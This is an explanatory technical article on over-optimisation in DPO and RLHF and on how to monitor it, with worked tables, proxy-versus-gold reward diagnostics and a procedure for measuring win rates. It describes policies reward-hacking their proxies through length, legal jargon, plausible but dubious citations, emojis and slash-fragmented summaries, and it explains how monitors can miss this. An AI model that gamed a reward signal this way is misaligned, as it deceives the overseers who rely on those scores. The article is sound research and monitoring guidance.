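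When fitted to these win rates, Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula had half the typical error of a quadratic in $D_{\text{KL}}$. But a quadratic in $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, which is essentially the shape Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-$n$ sampling, did about as well. The fit is good evidence that win rates rise and then fall once, and that $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ is a convenient horizontal axis. It is very weak evidence that performance declines for the same reason in DPO and reinforcement learning, since many processes produce a curve of this shape.

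### What the loss leaves open

For each pair, DPO's loss depends only on how much the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's has changed since training began. Training can therefore make both answers less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls proportionally more. The lost probability goes to answers outside the dataset.

Suppose the reference model answers a prompt with A 30% of the time, with B 30% of the time, and with something else, C, in the remaining 40%. A is acceptable with probability 0.9, B with probability 0.5 and C with probability 0.4. Raters compare A with B many times and prefer A in three comparisons out of four, but nobody rates C. The loss is then smallest when $\sigma$ of the margin equals 0.75, which means a margin of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. With $\beta = 0.5$, and with A and B equally likely under the reference model,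 the margin is $0.5\log(\pi_A/\pi_B)$, so A has to be nine times as probable as B. Many policies satisfy this:

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | Implicit reward of C | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Less of C | 81% | 9% | 10% | 0.562 | −0.69 | 0.81 |
| C unchanged | 54% | 6% | 40% | 0.562 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Mostly C | 9% | 1% | 90% | 0.562 | +0.41 | 0.45 |

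The three trained policies have the same loss, and further comparisons of A with B would not distinguish them. The last policy has learned the raters' preference perfectly but is worse than the model it started from. Its implicit reward is highest for C, which raters never compared with another answer. It is also 0.59 nats from the reference model, while the policy that leaves C unchanged is 0.22 nats away. DPO's loss has no term that measures this distance on the policy's own answers, so it doesn't favour the closer policy.

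Rafailov and colleagues prove a general version of this, under a condition that contradictory labels can satisfy. In their simplest case, the data contain two answers, and each is preferred to the other once. The loss is then equally low whether the policy splits its output evenly between them or produces only a third answer that is not in the data.

Training won't necessarily find such solutions. If each of the three answers above had its own parameter, every update would raise A's and lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. Training would then end at about 64% for A, 7% for B and 29% for C, with an average quality of 0.73, a clear improvement. But in a language model all answers share the same weights, so an update meant to make B less likely also changes the probability of answers that no rater has seen, and the loss cannot correct those side effects.

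To test the effect of shared weights, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to make three choices in a row, each from three options. It first learned from three demonstrated sequences and then from a single preference between two of them. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, substantial probability moved to sequences outside the preference data, often to only a few of them. The DPO results varied between runs, and in some the preferred sequence kept much of its probability. Such variation is expected if the loss does not determine the outcome. They chose the extreme case of a single preference to exaggerate the lack of data.

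Full-sized language models behave in a related way. During DPO, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers often both fall, so other answers must become more likely. Rafailov and colleagues think some of this is necessary, because the best policy may well write better answers than any in the dataset, and it can only do so by moving probability away from the dataset's answers. But the same loss also allows probability to move towards worse answers.

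They offer a second possible mechanism that works token by token. In a mathematical reading of DPO, a token's value depends on a soft maximum over the values of all the tokens that could follow it. Most of those continuations never occur in the data, so the model's estimates of their values affect the values of tokens that do occur. As $\beta$ shrinks, the soft maximum approaches the single highest estimate, which is the one most likely to be too high. This mechanism would help explain why loosely constrained runs decline most, but they ran no experiment that isolates it.

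Answer length does not seem to be the main cause of the decline, although models trained with DPO tend to write longer answers as training goes on. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the objective for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and the model still over-optimised. They also found that answer length alone predicted the implicit reward better in smaller models, which fits their faster decline, but also in tightly constrained runs, which decline less.

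How much harm the missing comparisons can do depends on how thinly the data cover some answers. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, use a standard measure of this. For a single prompt, the coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is

$$C^{\pi} = \sum_{y} \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y)}$$

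where $\pi_{\text{data}}(y)$ is how often answer $y$ appears in the data. For a policy that always gives the same answer, this is one divided by that answer's share of the data. In one of their simulations there are three possible answers, and the best makes up 93% of the data while the others make up 4% and 3%. The coefficient is about 1.1 for a policy that always gives the best answer and 33 for one that always gives the rarest.

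Known guarantees for DPO depend on the largest coefficient of any policy, here 33, even though the desired policy has a coefficient near 1. This is because DPO treats estimates for rare answers as if they were as reliable as those for common ones. If a few lucky comparisons make a rare answer look good, DPO does nothing to stop the policy from favouring it. In the simulation, DPO did worse than two methods that are more conservative about answers with little data, one of which is PEPO, the ensemble method that Barla and colleagues propose.

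### Declines over several epochs

Barla and colleagues also trained language models of 7 to 34 billion parameters with DPO and tested them after every epoch. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers written by a variety of models. They updated only small added matrices, called low-rank adapters, and set $\beta$ to 0.1. For the test, Llama-3-70B compared each tuned model's answers to the 805 prompts of the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark with those of the same model before preference tuning, so a win rate of 50% means that preference tuning produced no measured improvement.

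On every base model tested, DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped substantially. Prompt sampling is unlikely to explain this, since the standard errors reported for other methods on the same benchmark are only 1.2 to 1.6 points. However, the experiments used a single random seed, so the curves don't show how much the timing of the peak would vary across repeated runs.

Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, give figures for smaller models. They trained for five epochs on about 73,000 pairs, at $\beta = 0.01$, 0.05 and 0.5. The opponent was again the model before preference tuning, and they averaged the verdicts of two judges, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They used a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for judges' tendency to favour longer answers. Besides DPO, they tested SimPO, which uses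 no reference model and sets a fixed target for the gap between the policy's own scores for the two answers.

| Model | Method | Earlier win rate | Later win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | SimPO | about 37% | 5–20% |
| SmolLM2, 360 million parameters | DPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 71.8% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | DPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | about 44.7% | 11.8% |

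The SimPO result is the least informative of the three. Its peak of 37% was below 50%, so even at its best the model was worse than its starting point, and the later fall only made a poor result worse. DPO also did poorly on this model, peaking at 16.3%. Najafi and Fyshe could not reproduce SimPO's published advantage over DPO, and they note that its inventors had tested it only on models with about 8 billion parameters. Their result may reflect the very small size of the model more than SimPO itself.

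The 360-million-parameter model is a much clearer case of decline. After one epoch of DPO it beat its starting model on 71.8% of prompts, but after five epochs it had lost most of that gain. The drop was even larger for the 1-billion-parameter model, although its win rate was already below 50% when the fall began. That drop also depended on $\beta$, since the same model, data and method reached a win rate of 51.4% late in training with $\beta = 0.05$. Najafi and Fyshe had tuned their settings using the accuracy of the implicit reward on held-out pairs, which favoured $\beta = 0.01$ for every model.

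Their own method raises the combined probability of both answers in a pair, giving more weight to the preferred one. On the 1-billion-parameter model, it reached 62–67% within two epochs, then fell and settled at 51–54% by the fifth. This decline was smaller than DPO's at $\beta = 0.01$, but it shows that the problem is not confined to losses of DPO's type.

The number of epochs before the peak in one study does not reliably predict the number in another. Rafailov and colleagues saw the peak after a quarter of an epoch, Najafi and Fyshe's 360-million-parameter model performed best at the end of the first epoch, and Barla and colleagues' models kept improving for a few epochs. The runs differed in model size, $\beta$, learning rate and how many weights they updated. A team that evaluates only at the end of each epoch can also miss the peak. Najafi and Fyshe's model might already have been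 declining when it scored 71.8%.

### Choosing pairs from more samples

More data can also make DPO worse, even when the data seems better. Many teams now build their own preference pairs by having the starting model generate several answers to each prompt, scoring them with a reward model, and keeping the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. Generating more answers per prompt should give cleaner pairs, because the highest and lowest scores are then further apart.

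In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this with two Llama 3 models and two Mistral models, increasing the number of answers per prompt from 5 to 200. None of the four improved steadily. The instruction-tuned Llama model (8 billion parameters) got worse on AlpacaEval 2 as the number of answers grew, and the instruction-tuned Mistral model improved slightly, then declined.

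A comparison at 400 answers per prompt helps to locate the cause. In both of these runs on the Llama model, the preferred answer was the highest-scoring of 400. Only the rejected answer differed:

| Rejected answer | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Win rate on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring of 400 | 42.0% | 42.0% | 34.5% |
| Lowest-scoring of 5 | 49.1% | 50.2% | 37.3% |

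Arena-Hard is a second benchmark of difficult prompts. The decline seems to come from the rejected answers rather than from the reward model's mistakes about top-scoring answers, because the second run trained on the same kind of top-scoring answers and gained 7 points. When rewards are roughly normally distributed, the lowest of 5 answers is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 400 is about 3 below. An answer that bad is easy to tell from a good one, and the model hardly ever writes one, so learning to avoid it does little to improve typical answers.

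This decline does not show up in the training loss. In runs with 200 answers per prompt, Xiao and colleagues compared the loss for six ways of choosing the rejected answer, always using the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one. Rejecting the lowest-scoring answer gave the lowest loss, but the resulting model was worse than one trained with a rejected answer about two standard deviations below the mean. They take this as a sign of overfitting. A very small gap between the preferred and rejected answers also gave poor results. Pairs at two and one standard deviations above the mean gave a length-controlled win rate of only 34.6%, against 48.2% for pairs at two above and two below. No model trained on these datasets was worse than it was before DPO.

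These experiments vary the data but not the length of training, so they don't track a decline within a run. They do show that, with the same amount of training, a model with a lower DPO loss can give worse answers.

### Over-optimisation or overfitting?

Researchers disagree about whether the decline in DPO is the same phenomenon as the one in reinforcement learning. Barla and colleagues treat them as the same, because both methods estimate a reward from limited data and then maximise it as though the estimate were exact, though DPO does this in a single step. The algebra supports this view, since any policy trained with DPO is the best KL-penalised policy for its own implicit reward. In the example with A, B and C, a separate reward model fitted to the same comparisons could also have given C a high score, and reinforcement learning would then have moved the policy towards C. The effect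 of model size also supports this view, since it matches what Gao and colleagues found for reward models.

The case for separating them rests on how the errors arise. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, attribute much of the decline in reinforcement learning to errors the reward model makes on unfamiliar answers. They used the reward model's training data to estimate which next tokens were possible, and called an answer unsupported if it contained any other token. They paired answers from the training run with answers from the initial model and checked whether the reward model agreed with a gold model about which was better. The two models agreed on 75.9% of pairs with supported answers and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported answers grew as training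 went on.

Offline DPO has no such feedback loop between the policy's new answers and a reward model's mistakes. A DPO policy can drift towards bad answers through its shared weights, but training never samples those answers, so it cannot select the ones with the most inflated scores. Rafailov and colleagues use the term over-optimisation for both cases but accept that the causes may differ.

Overfitting is the natural alternative explanation, and the runs over several epochs are the best evidence for it. By the fifth epoch a model has seen every pair five times and may be memorising labels, including wrong ones. The low training loss that Xiao and colleagues saw alongside worse answers also looks like overfitting. But overfitting cannot easily explain a decline within the first epoch, when no pair has been repeated. It also fits poorly with the Pythia runs, where larger models declined less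 even though they usually memorise more easily. Barla and colleagues found that the checkpoint with the best win rate was not the one with the lowest loss on held-out pairs, so the two measures need not start to worsen at the same time.

The declines within one epoch are therefore better described as over-optimisation, with the training objective as the proxy. In longer runs, over-optimisation and memorisation are probably both present, and a falling win rate cannot distinguish them. A rising DPO loss on fresh pairs would show that memorisation contributes, but the model could still decline if that loss stayed steady or fell. In a dataset like UltraFeedback, other models generated the answers, so fresh pairs from it may contain nothing like what the policy now generates.

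## What reward scores show during training

A preference-tuning run produces several metrics without a separate evaluation, and most of them can keep improving while the model's answers get worse. The usefulness of each metric depends on which answers it covers and which model scores them.

| Score | Answers it covers | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | The policy's current answers to training prompts | The reward model used in training |
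| Held-out reward | The policy's current answers to fresh prompts | The reward model used in training |
| Independent reward | The policy's current answers | A reward model kept out of training |
| DPO loss, implicit-reward margin, implicit-reward accuracy | Answers in a preference dataset | The policy itself |

### The training reward, and the same model on fresh prompts

The training reward shows whether the optimisation is working. If it never rises, the learning rate may be too low, or the reward model may be scoring all the answers alike. A sudden drop can mean an unstable update or a bug.

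Reward scores alone cannot show over-optimisation, because each score is the sum of quality and an error, and the log records only that sum. If the average reward rises by 1 point, quality may have risen by 1 with no change in the errors, or it may have fallen by 1 while the average error rose by 2, and the log would look the same in both cases.

One common safeguard is to score answers to prompts outside the training set. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, for example, sampled 128 test prompts every five steps and scored the policy's answers with the reward model. This check can expose overfitting but not over-optimisation, because the reward model makes the same mistakes on new prompts.

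The legal-reasoning run in *Better Call Reward* shows how little it helps to measure reward on fresh prompts. Its proxy counted citations, legal jargon and words, but did not measure whether the answer was right. On the 320 held-out questions, training raised the average number of citations from 0.06 to 0.61 and of jargon terms from 0.09 to 1.08, and made the answers longer. The proxy score on those questions would therefore have risen too, while accuracy fell from 50% to 7%.

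Reward curves from different runs are comparable only if the same reward model produced the scores. The method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* updates the reward model as the policy trains, and its rewards are higher than those from a frozen reward model. Part of that update is designed to widen the differences between scores, so the higher curve is not evidence of better answers. Win rates are better evidence, and with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the method reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 28.4% for the same algorithm with a frozen reward model.

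### What an independent score can miss

A scorer not used in training can show that the proxy no longer tracks quality, but only if it doesn't share the proxy's mistakes. *Better Call Reward* also introduces a diagnostic score for how lawyerly an answer looks. It uses the same three features as the proxy and in practice depends almost entirely on length. Before training, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 on 84 held-out questions. After training, nearly every answer scored about 0.99 and almost all were wrong, so the diagnostic could no longer separate good answers from bad ones.

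The way an independent score combines outcomes can also hide a decline. In the legal run, the gold score gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. On the 320 questions, the proportions changed as follows:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 0.10 |
| After training | 7.2% | 3.7% | 89.1% | 0.03 |

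The average barely moved, because giving no answer scores the same as guessing. Most of the lost accuracy came from missing answers, which may have been partly due to the 256-token limit. The proxy rewarded longer responses than the limit allowed, so many were probably cut off before the final line, where the model was supposed to write yes or no. Plotting the share of responses with no answer would have revealed the problem far sooner than the average did.

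### DPO's loss, margin and accuracy

Offline DPO runs usually report three metrics computed on preference pairs: the loss, the average implicit-reward margin, and the accuracy, which is the share of pairs with a positive margin. On held-out pairs, these metrics show whether the policy has learned to tell preferred answers from rejected ones and whether it has begun to memorise its training pairs.

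Reward scores poorly predict the quality of the policy's own answers. Rafailov and colleagues compared implicit-reward accuracy with win rate across their summarisation runs and found little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and higher win rates. Among models of the same size, accuracy had no discernible relationship with win rate. The loss was about as uninformative, whereas in pretraining and instruction tuning a lower loss tends to mean a better model. A team that sees accuracy rise with win rate across model sizes could therefore wrongly trust it to choose between checkpoints of one model.

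Another number that causes alarm is the implicit reward of the preferred answers, which falls as those answers become less probable. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on answers like the preferred ones, so an average over preferred answers is close to an average over the reference model's own answers:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big] \approx -D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

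The right-hand side is zero at the start and becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. Rafailov and colleagues found that, on held-out data, win rate rose as this quantity first fell, then declined as the quantity fell further. A falling value therefore does not show whether win rate has peaked.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, explain why numbers based on fixed pairs can mislead. They argue that an evaluation should weight each answer by how often the model writes it and favour one answer over another when raters do. They prove that only win rate and close variants of it satisfy their formal version of these requirements. DPO's loss and accuracy don't, because they weight answers by how often they appear in the dataset. An average reward over the policy's own answers meets the requirements if the Bradley-Terry model holds. The proof takes the raters'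 preferences as given, so it doesn't address bias in the judge.

A lower DPO loss can therefore accompany a lower win rate, and Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate. An invented example shows how both can fall. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write a good, a fair or a poor answer to a prompt. The dataset contains equal numbers of good-fair and fair-poor pairs, all labelled correctly, and $\beta$ is 1. The loss on a pair is then $-\log\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_w+\pi_l}$, where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the policy's probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers. The win rate is measured against the reference model, the better answer always wins, and a tie counts as half a win.

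| Checkpoint | Good | Fair | Poor | Accuracy | Average margin | DPO loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 80% | 9% | 11% | 50% | 0.99 | 0.453 | 73% |
| Later | 50% | 48% | 2% | 100% | 1.61 | 0.357 | 66% |

All three DPO numbers improve between the checkpoints, but the win rate falls by 7 points. The earlier policy ranks fair and poor answers in the wrong order, which greatly increases its loss on half of the dataset, although it writes such answers only 20% of the time. The later policy corrects that mistake but writes far fewer good answers. There are no wrong labels or unseen answers here, so the problem comes only from how the loss weights the pairs. A policy that separated both kinds of pair well would have a lower loss and a higher win rate than either checkpoint. The loss is still informative, but a drop in it does not show that the later checkpoint writes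 better answers.

### Reading two curves together

Since no single reward curve is enough, the usual remedy is to plot a proxy score $P$ beside a gold score $G$. If $Q$ is the average true quality and $b_P$ and $b_G$ are the two evaluators' average errors, the changes between two checkpoints are

$$\Delta P = \Delta Q + \Delta b_P, \qquad \Delta G = \Delta Q + \Delta b_G$$

A constant error cancels out of both equations, so Yang and colleagues are right that it cannot make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises. When the gold score falls by more than chance would explain, either quality has fallen or the gold model scores the policy's current answers lower than earlier answers of equal quality.

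The size of the gap between the curves is much weaker evidence because it depends on the scores' units. If the gold score equals true quality and the proxy score is twice as large, the gap widens from 1 to 3 as quality improves from 1 to 3, even though both scores rank every answer correctly.

The direction of an average can also mislead if one evaluator compresses part of the scale. Suppose a model's answers to two prompts both score 0 at an early checkpoint, then −1 and 3 at a later one. The proxy's average rises from 0 to 1. A gold model that gives the same scores but caps them at 0.5 would rank the answers identically, yet its average would fall from 0 to −0.25. To rule this out, one can count the prompts on which each evaluator scores the later answer higher. Here, both would do so on one prompt out of two.

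Yang and colleagues concede a more serious objection, which is that the gold model's errors may change along with the policy. Late answers can be as unlike the gold model's training data as the proxy's, and the gold model may underrate a new style that people would like. Rescoring the same answers with an unrelated evaluator is a partial check. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did this for five training methods, each applied to a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that summarised Reddit posts. They compared the summaries with human-written ones, using first their gold reward model and then Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model from a different family. The win rate for ordinary training was 21.0% with the gold model and 13.3% with Gemma, and for their own method it was 60.0% and 43.7%. Another method's win rate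 was 22 points lower with Gemma, but the ranking of the five stayed the same.

This supports trusting comparisons between models more than absolute levels. However, Ono and colleagues rescored only fully trained policies, so the check does not confirm that quality fell within a run. Confirming that would require scoring the best and last checkpoints with the second evaluator. Two evaluators can also share a bias, such as scoring long answers too highly, so it would help to have people compare a sample from the two checkpoints. Where part of a task has a checkable answer, as in the legal run, checking it directly avoids much of this problem.

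### Correlation, regret gap and agreement

Some teams condense the two curves into a single number. *Better Call Reward* uses two such monitors. The first is a rolling correlation between the proxy and gold scores of the most recent 128 answers, which in that run meant the last four updates. The idea has a good theoretical basis, since further optimisation improves quality only while reward and quality still go together among the policy's current answers. The other monitor is the regret gap, the gain in proxy score that a gain in gold score does not match:

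$$\text{RG}_t = \big[\bar P_t - \bar P_0\big] - \alpha\big[\bar G_t - \bar G_0\big], \qquad \alpha = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\bar P, \bar G)}{\operatorname{Var}(\bar G)}$$

Bars denote smoothed scores. The factor $\alpha$ converts gold units into proxy units. It comes from the first tenth of the run, a warm-up period in which the two scores supposedly rise together.

The invented series below has ten measurements of each average score. The correlation covers the latest three measurements, and the first three are the warm-up. During the warm-up, the proxy score rises by 0.4 whenever the gold score rises by 0.2, so $\alpha$ is 2. At measurement 7, for example, the regret gap is $1.80 - 2 \times 0.20 = 1.40$.

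| Measurement | Proxy | Gold | Correlation | Regret gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | – | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 1.70 | 0.40 | −0.80 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 1.80 | 0.20 | −0.93 | 1.40 |
| 8 | 1.80 | 0.10 | −0.94 | 1.60 |
| 9 | 1.81 | 0.11 | −0.42 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.60 |

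The correlation turns negative at measurement 6, just after the gold score's peak. By measurement 10 it is back to 1.00, although the gold score has lost most of its gain. Both curves have gone flat, so a fluctuation of 0.01 now determines the correlation.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* notes that late in training, reward models often give nearly identical scores to all the answers in a group. This also degrades the training signal, because standard GRPO divides each reward difference by the spread within the group, which turns tiny differences into full-sized updates. It is therefore sensible to log the spread of both scores and ignore the correlation when either spread is very small.

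Even without flattening, a correlation over 128 answers is imprecise. Its standard error is about 0.09 if the two scores are unrelated and the answers independent, so the legal run's final value of −0.020 is indistinguishable from zero, and *Better Call Reward* treats it that way. Pooling answers from different prompts can also mislead. If easy prompts get high scores from both evaluators, the correlation will be positive even when the proxy cannot rank the answers to any one prompt. Calculating the correlation separately for each prompt avoids this.

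The regret gap does not recover when the curves flatten, but it can give a warning too early. In the table it becomes positive at measurement 4, while the gold score is still rising, because the proxy has begun to rise faster relative to the gold score. The gap also depends on a warm-up in which both scores rise. In the legal run it ended at 1.097, but held-out accuracy was already falling during the warm-up while the proxy rose, so the two scores were probably not rising together. If they move in opposite directions then, $\alpha$ is negative, and a later fall in the gold score makes the regret gap smaller. If the gold score hardly moves during the warm-up, $\alpha$ is mostly noise.

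Ono and colleagues used a simpler monitor. Every 50 steps, they measured how often the proxy and the gold model ranked pairs of answers from the current policy in the same order. Random guessing would give about 50% agreement. In ordinary training with Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the spread, agreement fell towards 50% as the policy moved away from the reference model. The proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward collapsed. Averaged over three seeds, the 1-billion-parameter model's win rate peaked at 55.8% and ended at 21.0%.

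This monitor uses the policy's current answers, so it can show a reward model losing accuracy during a run. The proxies for the 1-billion- and 2.8-billion-parameter policies started with similar agreement, but the one for the smaller policy deteriorated much faster, which a test before training would not have revealed.

High agreement does not guarantee a good policy. Ono and colleagues also trained a proxy on 2.3 million preference pairs. Using this proxy, Dr.GRPO averaged 59.8% agreement and finished with a win rate of 64.1%. Their own method reduces or reverses updates when a small change to the reward model would flip the updates' direction. One setting of it averaged 69.2% agreement but finished with a win rate of 43.0%. Both results come from single runs.

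Agreement also ignores how serious a mistake is. Suppose the proxy ranks eight answers to one prompt perfectly, except that it puts the worst one at the top. Only 7 of the 28 pairs are in the wrong order, so agreement is 75%, yet training will favour the worst answer most. Agreement can also drop to 50% harmlessly when the answers have become almost equally good. Like the correlation and the regret gap, it relies on gold scores for the current answers, so any errors in those scores affect it too.

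### Reading the highest-scoring answers

A monitor may show that something has gone wrong but not what the policy has learned to do. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* lists length, markdown formatting and superficial cues such as emojis among the patterns that policies exploit to raise their reward. An average reward doesn't reveal the use of emojis, but someone who sorts a late batch by reward and reads the top twenty answers may well notice it. A random sample from the same checkpoint then shows whether the habit is widespread, and the top answers from an early checkpoint show whether it is new.

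One can test whether the proxy overrates a habit such as using emojis by deleting the emojis from each answer, leaving everything else unchanged, and scoring both versions with the proxy and the gold model. If the proxy's score drops while the gold score stays the same or rises, the proxy is probably overrating emojis. Counting emojis at each checkpoint would then show when the policy began to exploit the error.

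Sample outputs from Ono and colleagues show that such a problem can be obvious. For a post by a teenager who wants to let a girl down gently, the Dr.GRPO policy's summary begins "talks/ possible dates/ feelings for girl/ situation changed" and continues in fragments separated by slashes. Its gold score is −8.56, compared with −0.44 for the human-written summary. A policy trained with another method against the same kind of proxy also wrote slash-separated fragments, which suggests that the proxy rewarded them, but one post is not enough to establish this.

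Automatic checks of form cannot replace reading the answers. In the legal run, a script extracted 12 case names from the trained model's answers to 84 held-out questions, and all 12 passed a test of whether they looked like case names. One of them, "Boxx v. Long", appeared five times in answers to different questions, which would have given a reader good reason to look it up.

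## How to measure win rate across checkpoints

Reading answers one by one shows how a model has changed, but only on a few prompts. A win rate extends the comparison to hundreds. The win rate depends on the prompts, the opponent and the judge as well as the checkpoint, so win rates within a run are comparable only if everything except the checkpoint stays the same.

### The procedure

1. Choose several hundred prompts that played no part in training, and keep the same set for the whole run.
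2. Fix the sampling settings, including the temperature, the system prompt and the maximum answer length.
3. Generate the opponent's answers once and save them.
4. Fix the exact version of the judge and the wording of its instructions.
5. Generate answers from every checkpoint, including the starting model.
6. Show the judge each pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time.
7. Count a win as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0, and take the average.
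8. Report the average answer length beside each win rate, with the share of answers that hit the length limit.

Barla and colleagues took a similar approach when they tracked DPO over several epochs. Their models wrote up to 1,024 tokens per answer, always taking the most probable next token. This makes the answers repeatable but leaves out the variety that users would see at a normal temperature. They ran the judge on their own machines. A local judge doesn't change, whereas a company can update or withdraw a hosted one mid-project. If that happens, the new judge should rejudge the saved answers from every checkpoint. Otherwise, a jump in the curve could come from the change of judge.

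Timings reported by Barla and colleagues suggest that monitoring win rate during training is practical, although they call it impossible. With an 8-billion-parameter model, generating and judging answers to 805 prompts took about 30 minutes on one GPU, compared with 3.6 hours for an epoch of ordinary training. The 30-minute figure was for their ensemble method, which generates answers more slowly than a single DPO model.

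The swap in step 6 is there because many judges favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. Let $v_i$ be the checkpoint's result on prompt $i$ when its answer comes first, and $v_i'$ its result when its answer comes second. Over $n$ prompts,

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(v_i + v_i'\big)$$

Judging each pair of answers in both orders stops position bias from favouring either side, but the bias still pulls the win rate towards 50% and can hide a real difference. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer gives every checkpoint 50%. It helps to log how often the verdict changes with the order.

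Counting ties differently can change a win rate considerably. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two Mistral models, one trained with the paper's data-filtering method, DMAPO, and the other with SimPO. GPT-4o preferred the DMAPO model's answer on 50.4% of 129 prompts and the SimPO model's on 27.1%, and called the rest ties. The DMAPO model's win rate is 50% if ties count as losses, 62% if they count as half a win, and 65% if they are excluded.

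It may be better not to let the judge declare ties. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* that allowing ties increased position bias. A close pair can still be counted as a tie if the judge prefers a different response when the order is swapped.

The length limit matters most late in a run. If later checkpoints produce longer answers, the limit will cut off more of those answers mid-sentence, and the judge will probably mark them down. Raising the limit may then remove a fall in win rate.

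### Choosing an opponent

| Opponent | Advantage | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Shows what preference tuning has added, starting from 50% | Late changes, once most comparisons are easy wins, and faults that both models share |
| Answer from the dataset | Needs no extra model | Changes on prompts where the dataset's answer is very good or very bad |
| Fixed strong model | Lets a team compare separate runs | Changes in a model that loses nearly every comparison |
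| Previous checkpoint | Keeps win rates near 50%, where they are most sensitive | Slow decline, and the total change since the start |

The starting model is a sensible default opponent for following one run, but a poor basis for comparing different base models. Barla and colleagues' ensemble method reached win rates of 76.1% with a Llama model and 87.2% with a Mistral model, each against its own starting point. These figures do not show that the tuned Mistral model was better, because its opponent may have been weaker.

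Rafailov and colleagues measured win rates against the dataset's own summaries, which works well if the summaries are fairly even in quality. UltraFeedback's answers come from many models, so the quality of the comparison answer varies from prompt to prompt. The win rate also depends on whether the comparison uses the preferred or the rejected answer, because the rejected one is easier to beat.

The previous checkpoint is the riskiest opponent to use when looking for late decline. Suppose each of ten successive checkpoints wins 48.5% of comparisons with the one before. With 805 prompts, each result is within one standard error of 50%, so no single result is clear evidence of decline. But if the losses accumulate as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the last checkpoint would win only 35% of comparisons with the one from which the decline began. Comparing every checkpoint with the same opponent,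 and the best-looking checkpoint directly with the latest, would reveal the decline.

### How a weak opponent hides late changes

The Bradley-Terry model converts a win rate $p$ into a difference in reward between the checkpoint and its opponent:

$$r_{\text{checkpoint}} - r_{\text{opponent}} = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A win rate of 75% corresponds to a reward lead of 1.10, 90% to 2.20 and 95% to 2.94. Going from 90% to 95% therefore takes about as much extra reward as going from 50% to 68%. The table shows how a 0.3 drop in a checkpoint's reward changes its win rate, depending on how far ahead of the opponent it was.

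| Win rate before | Lead in reward | Win rate after | Fewer wins in 805 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 42.6% | 60 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 69.0% | 49 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 87.0% | 24 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 93.4% | 13 |

The same decline reduces wins by 60 against an equal opponent but by only 13 against a very weak one. Random error also shrinks as the win rate approaches 100%, but more slowly than the drop in wins does, so detecting a small decline takes about five times as many prompts at a 95% win rate as at 50%. An opponent that is much too strong causes the same problem near 0%.

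A weak opponent leaves little room for the win rate to rise. Yao and colleagues compared Mistral-7B with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval. The Mistral model already won 96.0% of the comparisons before any further tuning. Its win rate was between 95.5% and 96.3% after training with six of the seven standard methods they tried, and 86.1% after the seventh, supervised fine-tuning.

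On this test, the DMAPO model reached 98.0% and the SimPO model 95.5%. This 2.5-point gap corresponds to a reward difference of 0.84, which predicts that the DMAPO model would win about 70% of direct comparisons with the SimPO model. When GPT-4o compared the two directly on the other 129 prompts, the DMAPO model won 62%, counting ties as half. The prediction is uncertain because it depends on only 15 losses by the DMAPO model and 34 by the SimPO model. The direct comparison puts the models much further apart on the win-rate scale and needed far fewer prompts.

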